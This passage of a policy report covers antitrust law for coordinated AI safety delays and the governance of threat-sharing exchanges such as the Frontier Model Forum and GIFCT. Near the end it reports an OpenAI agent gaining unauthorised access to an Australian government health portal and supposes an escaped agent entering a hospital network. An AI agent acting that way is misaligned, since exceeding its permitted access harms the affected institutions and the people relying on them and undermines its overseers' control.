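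The Schiff–Banks bill gives companies more certainty than the amendment. The bill protects the agreement to delay, whereas the amendment protects the exchange of information and help used to coordinate the delay, which leaves it less clear whether the agreement itself is protected. Under the amendment, a decision by either agency could also remove the protection. A new administration that viewed the same project differently could then expose the companies to claims for damages.

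Neither proposal was law by 5 December. Reports differ on how far the exemption got in the defence bill. Gold (2026) wrote in September that senators "had secured" it earlier in the year, but the article is headlined *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Latta joined the sponsors of the separate Schiff–Banks bill the day after the House passed its defence bill. He may still have needed another way to get the exemption passed, but members of Congress often pursue both routes at once. Congressional leaders had not released the final defence text by 3 December, so it was unclear whether it would include the exemption.

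### The dispute over a waiver

The argument became much more public on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators, which doesn't require competitors to coordinate. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits. Governments would later extend these to other countries, with ways to verify compliance.

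The second step could include checkpoints. For example, a developer whose model could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before going further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers.

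A narrow waiver makes sense if companies face the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe, because an agreement to slow down together is the kind most likely to be illegal per se. A waiver tied to particular checkpoints could permit such an agreement while leaving the companies to compete on price and quality.

There is also a good case that the talks on a standards body need no waiver. Chris Lehane of OpenAI takes this view because each company could still decide when to release its models. The NCRPA also gives standards organisations rule-of-reason treatment, although it doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part in them. If the companies go ahead without a waiver, they don't have to wait for Congress or imply that ordinary safety work is illegal. But this argument covers only the talks as Lehane described them, so it would not apply to a joint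 limit on training.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, sees a different danger, that leading companies could use an exemption to keep competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted by Mondaq. If the leading developers agreed on tests that cost $50 million per model, testing one model would take 0.5% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half for a company that earns $100 million. The tests might be worth having, but the leaders would also profit if the cost drove smaller rivals out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies share this concern. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

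Ferguson isn't hostile to all guidance on cooperation. He voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines when he was an FTC commissioner.

Other officials argue that current law is enough. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said it already deals with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and cited the 2014 statement as a precedent.

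The best argument made by opponents of an exemption from competition law is that a company worried about its own model can delay it without asking anyone. If the model could harm customers, the threat of lawsuits should already give the company a reason to wait. An exemption might also encourage companies to present ordinary collusion as safety work, and courts would have to tell the two apart with little experience of either AI or the new law.

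This argument is convincing for sharing attack data, which few enforcers seem eager to punish. It is weaker for races between developers, because being free to pause alone doesn't help a company that would lose by doing so. Meeting with Woodward also gives a company no defence if a private plaintiff sues.

Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, including prompt review letters. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition at all, because other social goals could then justify restraints too. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts it quoted. It had also signed the letter asking Congress to extend the 2015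 Act, which contains an antitrust exemption.

Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than a statute, which matters when the technology changes every few months. Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill reply in Just Security that guidance can't stop private or state lawsuits, and that the 2014 statement was insufficient for this reason. They have an interest in the outcome because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

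Much of the dispute comes from treating threat sharing and agreements to delay as the same activity. Guidance modelled on the 2014 statement would probably be enough to get companies to share more jailbreaks and threat indicators, though a statute would reassure cautious lawyers more. Guidance would help far less with a binding agreement to delay, because an agency can promise not to sue but can't make an illegal agreement legal. That would take an exemption or a government order, and both are politically difficult. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN.

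### European law

A US exemption would not protect companies in the European Union. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices whose object or effect is to restrict competition, if they may affect trade between member states. The ban does not apply if companies show that their agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains only necessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place.

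Regulation 2023/1066 makes joint research easier by automatically exempting qualifying agreements between competitors with a combined market share of no more than 25%. It is based on the view that cooperation is most useful when partners have complementary skills, as an AI developer and a specialist in biological risks would. Two competitors with market shares of 15% and 12% would exceed the limit, but they could still try to justify their agreement individually under Article 101.

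The regulation does not give this automatic exemption to agreements that fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output. Companies would therefore need to justify a coordinated delay separately, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if it rejects their justification. If Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, Alder and Birch could gain protection in the United States by notifying the US government of a worldwide delay, but they could still face an EU case.

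## Who is admitted, who decides and who can check

If the law lets competitors exchange attack reports, the members of an exchange mostly decide which competitors take part. They also decide what outsiders can learn about the exchange and how to treat customers whose conversations end up in a report.

### Who gets in, and at what price

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) sets three conditions for applicants in the 2024 version of its *Membership* page. An applicant must be able to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a record of safety work, and commit to taking part in the FMF. The safety record must include published guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, a review process that can delay or stop a release, and support for outside evaluations. Members also promise at least three years of funding.

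The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer several months behind the leaders can therefore meet the capability condition.

The FMF doesn't publish its membership fee, but its accounts suggest that each member pays about $500,000 a year, or $1.5 million over the minimum term. Siviq, a website that republishes US tax filings, shows $2 million in dues for the year to June 2024, when four companies had directors on the board. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $3 million for the following year, when the FMF had six members. A fee of $500,000 would be 5% of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in $10 million a year.

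Each member company appoints one director, so an applicant's potential rivals hold all six board seats. Four of the six directors listed in the annual report work in policy or global affairs. The tax filing counted the company directors as "independent", but on a US tax form the term mainly means that the FMF doesn't pay them or do business with them.

| Body | Who can join | Cost | Who controls it |
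|---|---|---|---|
| FMF | Companies with frontier models and a safety record | Probably about $500,000 a year | One director per member |
| RH-ISAC, for retail and hospitality | Companies in those industries, after vetting | An annual fee | A board of members' security chiefs |
| CoSAI | Anyone can contribute to technical work | Free for contributors; sponsors pay | Mainly sponsors' representatives |
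| OWASP | Anyone | Free to take part; about $50 a year to vote | A board that members elect |

The more open bodies mostly write guidance, which they want to be widely read. A body that handles working attacks has better reasons to stay small. If each member has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 11% with six members and 91% with 120. The FMF also argues that its members are the companies most directly involved in building defences against the risks its agreement covers.

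But a much larger group can sustain an exchange, at least for ordinary threat intelligence. RH-ISAC's *Year in Review 2025* (2026) reports that the centre has 333 core members and that 59% of members actively share intelligence. Even at that rate, the centre has far more sources than the FMF could have with six members.

A start-up outside the FMF may face the same jailbreak as OpenAI with no warning and few staff to find it. Developers that publish their weights can join, as Meta did, but those outside miss warnings they especially need before release, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Academic researchers can't meet the capability condition. They can report a flaw to a member company, but they can't check whether the other members already know about it.

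Chinese companies are the hardest case. Anthropic has accused three of them of copying Claude, so telling them how developers detect copying would be self-defeating. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak would count. US export restrictions are another obstacle, and in 2019 they led FIRST, the association behind the Traffic Light Protocol, to suspend Huawei. Meserole asked Congress in June for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under export law. Yet people in many countries run Alibaba's Qwen models, and they stay exposed to an attack if nobody tells Alibaba about it.

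Tiered access is a reasonable compromise. The FMF has already proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests. Companies would publish some results, share others only within networks of trusted experts and keep the rest private. An exchange could treat attacks similarly. If Alder found a new jailbreak, the developers of the affected models would receive the full text. Vetted start-ups, researchers and ISAC analysts would receive a description and a detector, and the public would learn the type of attack after the fix. Gekker and colleagues call for vetting staff who handle sensitive AI capabilities. Vetting individuals instead of employers would let a university researcher into the middle tier.

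A start-up that receives only the detector can't find out whether the jailbreak works on its own model. The exchange's staff could run the attack on that model and report the result without revealing the jailbreak's text. Members may also be tempted to put embarrassing reports in the most restricted tier. To limit this, the exchange could move each report to a less restricted tier after, say, 90 days unless a member gives a written reason not to.

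### What an exchange could safely publish

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how members implement and use the FMF's agreement. The FMF has since said that the exchange works, but gave no figures. The public knows far more about the decline of CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing because a government inspector could examine its records. The FMF has announced no comparable outside review.

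Secrecy protects members' identities as well as the text of attacks, because in a group of six even a statistic can identify a member. If the Frontier Model Forum reported one biological finding in a quarter, and a member had delayed a model in the same quarter, journalists would connect the two. The Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear penalties or a competitive disadvantage.

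These are good reasons to choose the figures carefully, but not to withhold them all. Organisations that handle equally sensitive material publish totals. The Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) reports more than 350,000 actions against accounts, web addresses and content through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signals about child sexual abuse. The FMF could publish similar totals once a year.

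| Figure | What it would show | How to limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, by broad type | Whether members use the exchange | Merge any category with fewer than five reports |
| Members that sent a report, and the largest sender's share | Whether it depends on one company | Leave out names |
| Typical and longest time from report to fix | Whether warnings lead to action | Include only attacks that members have fixed, and count the rest separately |
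| Share of attacks that worked on another member's model | Whether one company's finding helps the others | Combine all models |
| Account suspensions that members reversed | How often sharing harms innocent users | Leave out case details |

The median time to fix an attack can hide a long delay. If members fix five attacks in three to seven days and a sixth in 200 days, the median is still a week or less. Counting reports alone also rewards members for sending trivial ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, treats what happens after a report as a separate design question.

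An independent reviewer could check what the totals leave out by picking 30 of a year's reports at random and asking each recipient whether it tested the attack, what it changed and when. If 24 of the 30 had led to a fix, the true share for all reports would probably lie between about 63% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful exchange from one whose reports rarely lead to fixes. Members could remove attack details from the published review but not its conclusions.

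### When the report is about a person

Reports about attackers sometimes have to include personal data. An attacker's network address may change within minutes, but a payment card or a distinctive series of prompts can link accounts at several companies.

The same details can spread a mistake. Suppose Alder suspends 1,000 accounts and is wrong about 50. If the other five members of an exchange automatically block the same people, those 50 lose access to all six companies' models. If each of the other five investigates for itself and catches 80% of Alder's mistakes, each wrongly blocks ten of the 50. Most of the 50 would keep access to at least one company's models if the remaining mistakes were independent, but the companies may all misread the evidence in the same way.

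Companies can reinforce a mistake by relying on each other's decisions. For example, if Birch suspends an account because Alder did, Alder may then treat Birch's decision as confirmation. Each record should therefore show whether a company made its own finding or relied on someone else's.

Conversations may also reach governments. According to Meserole, many frontier developers already have voluntary channels with the US government. These channels don't have to carry customers' data, though passing on a conversation may save lives in an emergency, such as a credible plan to attack a hospital. But information shared for one purpose can be used for another. Even the 2015 Act lets agencies use cyber threat indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud and espionage.

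The 2015 Act exempts this information from public-records requests. Meserole asked for clarity on when the public could obtain other sensitive information that companies give agencies voluntarily. Confidentiality hides unfixed flaws from attackers, but also makes it harder for users to discover that an agency has their prompts.

Safeguards can reduce these risks without ending the exchange. Suppose Alder suspends Dana, a biology teacher, after her questions about viruses trigger a filter.

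- **Minimisation.** Alder shares a detection rule and a protected form of her account details, which recipients can compare with their own records. It doesn't send her lesson plans, and recipients delete the record after a fixed period unless they find misuse themselves.
- **Appeal.** If Birch blocks Dana, it tells her that another company's information contributed to the decision and lets her ask a person to review it. If Alder reverses its suspension, it sends a correction to everyone who received the report.
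- **Limits on use.** Recipients can't block Dana on Alder's word alone, use her data for marketing, or give it to a government without a legal order or an emergency.

If a suspect is a real attacker, telling them about the evidence can help them avoid detection next time. Birch could delay the notice in serious cases if someone outside the investigation approves the delay. EU data protection law already gives people some of these rights. For example, with some exceptions, they can have a person review fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

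### The counter-terrorism hash database

Social media companies have faced many of these problems for nearly a decade. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a shared database. Other members compare uploads with the database and apply their own rules to any match. Much of the matching still works if someone has cropped or compressed the file.

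GIFCT (2025) counted 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in the database in 2024. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025 (GIFCT, 2026). These figures can't be added together, because one item can have several hashes. GIFCT has a procedure for alerting members during attacks with an online element, such as a killer's livestream. It used the procedure seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025.

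A hash identifies a file but doesn't record why someone posted it. A journalist, a human rights archive and a recruiter may all upload the same clip. In 2020, Human Rights Watch warned that platforms were removing videos that could serve as evidence of war crimes. The same year, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek described arrangements like GIFCT's as "content cartels", in which large companies jointly make decisions about speech with little outside accountability. Outsiders can't easily check the database because a list of hashes doesn't show the underlying files.

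Context matters less for child protection databases, because an image of abuse is generally illegal whoever posts it. Their hashes may also go through a central check. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, assesses an image or video before creating a hash for it, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. GIFCT relies more on its members' judgement. If 1% of its 408,000 items didn't belong in the database, members would be searching for about 4,000 items by mistake.

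Critics also objected to the database's scope. It originally relied on a United Nations sanctions list made up largely of Islamist groups, so it left out much far-right material. GIFCT later added categories, and VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database* (2023) page includes an assessment of how to broaden them further while protecting rights. Broader categories reduce the imbalance but require members to make more difficult judgements.

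Other reforms deal with accuracy. GIFCT (2024) describes workshops that encouraged members to label hashes and give feedback on one another's entries. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that START, a US research consortium on terrorism, then recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, and that GIFCT planned to adopt them during 2025. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) says the revised procedure for attacks is also more transparent. Members' investigators want to share more, but GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* says this requires guardrails and consultation with human rights groups.

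Labels and feedback help members correct entries, but if someone's video is wrongly removed, nobody can trace the error until that person learns that a shared hash was involved. AI developers should expect more such errors, because prompts depend on context even more than videos do. A question about how a virus spreads could come from someone with a legitimate reason to ask or from someone planning an attack. AI companies would do better to copy GIFCT's rule that each member decides for itself how to respond to a match than to treat a match as proof.

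### Who keeps the purpose honest

The FMF's agreement limits members to safety and security uses, but the FMF hasn't said who investigates violations or what the penalty is. The FMF's work on adversarial distillation already mixes commercial and safety aims.

Mixed motives aren't always a reason to stop sharing reports, and governments have a legitimate interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from hostile states. But members may come to describe any successful rival as a threat. One useful test is whether they would share the same report if the accused company were a small American start-up. Members could also be required to state, before sending a report, what harm they expect apart from lost revenue.

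Control over admission can also serve commercial or national ends. In 2024 WIRED reported that GIFCT's board, which included representatives of large platforms, had kept TikTok out. TikTok's Chinese ownership may justify caution about sensitive data, but the directors also worked for its competitors. If an outside body heard appeals from rejected applicants, it would be easier to tell whether a rejection was motivated by caution or by competition.

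The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning raises the same question on a larger scale. It is modelled on FINRA, which answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. People from outside the industry also outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The AI companies' authority would have no government overseer, which is the main limit on members' control of FINRA. Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI, according to Stan.

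A reasonable argument for self-regulation is that the companies know the technology and can change a rule within weeks, while a government overseer may bring its own agenda, such as helping domestic companies beat foreign ones. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to both executives and officials making these decisions in private, and asks for representative, transparent and accountable governance. Giving officials seats on the board would therefore meet only part of the objection. Independent directors and a published annual review would do more, though the directors would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a commercial dispute is presented as a safety issue.

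### Warnings that cross borders

AI agents and attackers operate across borders more easily than the arrangements for warning about them do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics. According to Fladgate, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this about three months later, on 23 September. In such cases, the developer and the foreign agency each need a contact who can act within hours, even if the public is told later.

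Governments cooperate more on testing than on urgent warnings about models. In November 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya, the EU and five other countries launched a network of government AI institutes. China was not a founding member. Members have run joint tests of models in several languages, which can reveal that a safeguard works in English but fails in another language. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and chose one that emphasises measurement and evaluation.

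Broader plans are at an early stage. On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory coalition, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham is due to present his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida this month, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of principles that King Charles had promoted. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but there is no provision for a channel for sharing threat information.

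The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step gave American and Chinese developers a way to warn each other about an attack or an escaped agent.

A US–China channel could begin by sharing very little information. If an agent from an American company entered a Chinese hospital's network, the company could give the time, the affected addresses and a contact who could shut the agent down. It wouldn't have to reveal the model's weights, its safeguards or the flaw the agent had used. Each side would still worry that the other might use a warning to locate weak systems, or call a deliberate intrusion an accident. Those fears justify limiting what a warning contains, but the hospital would still need the contact.
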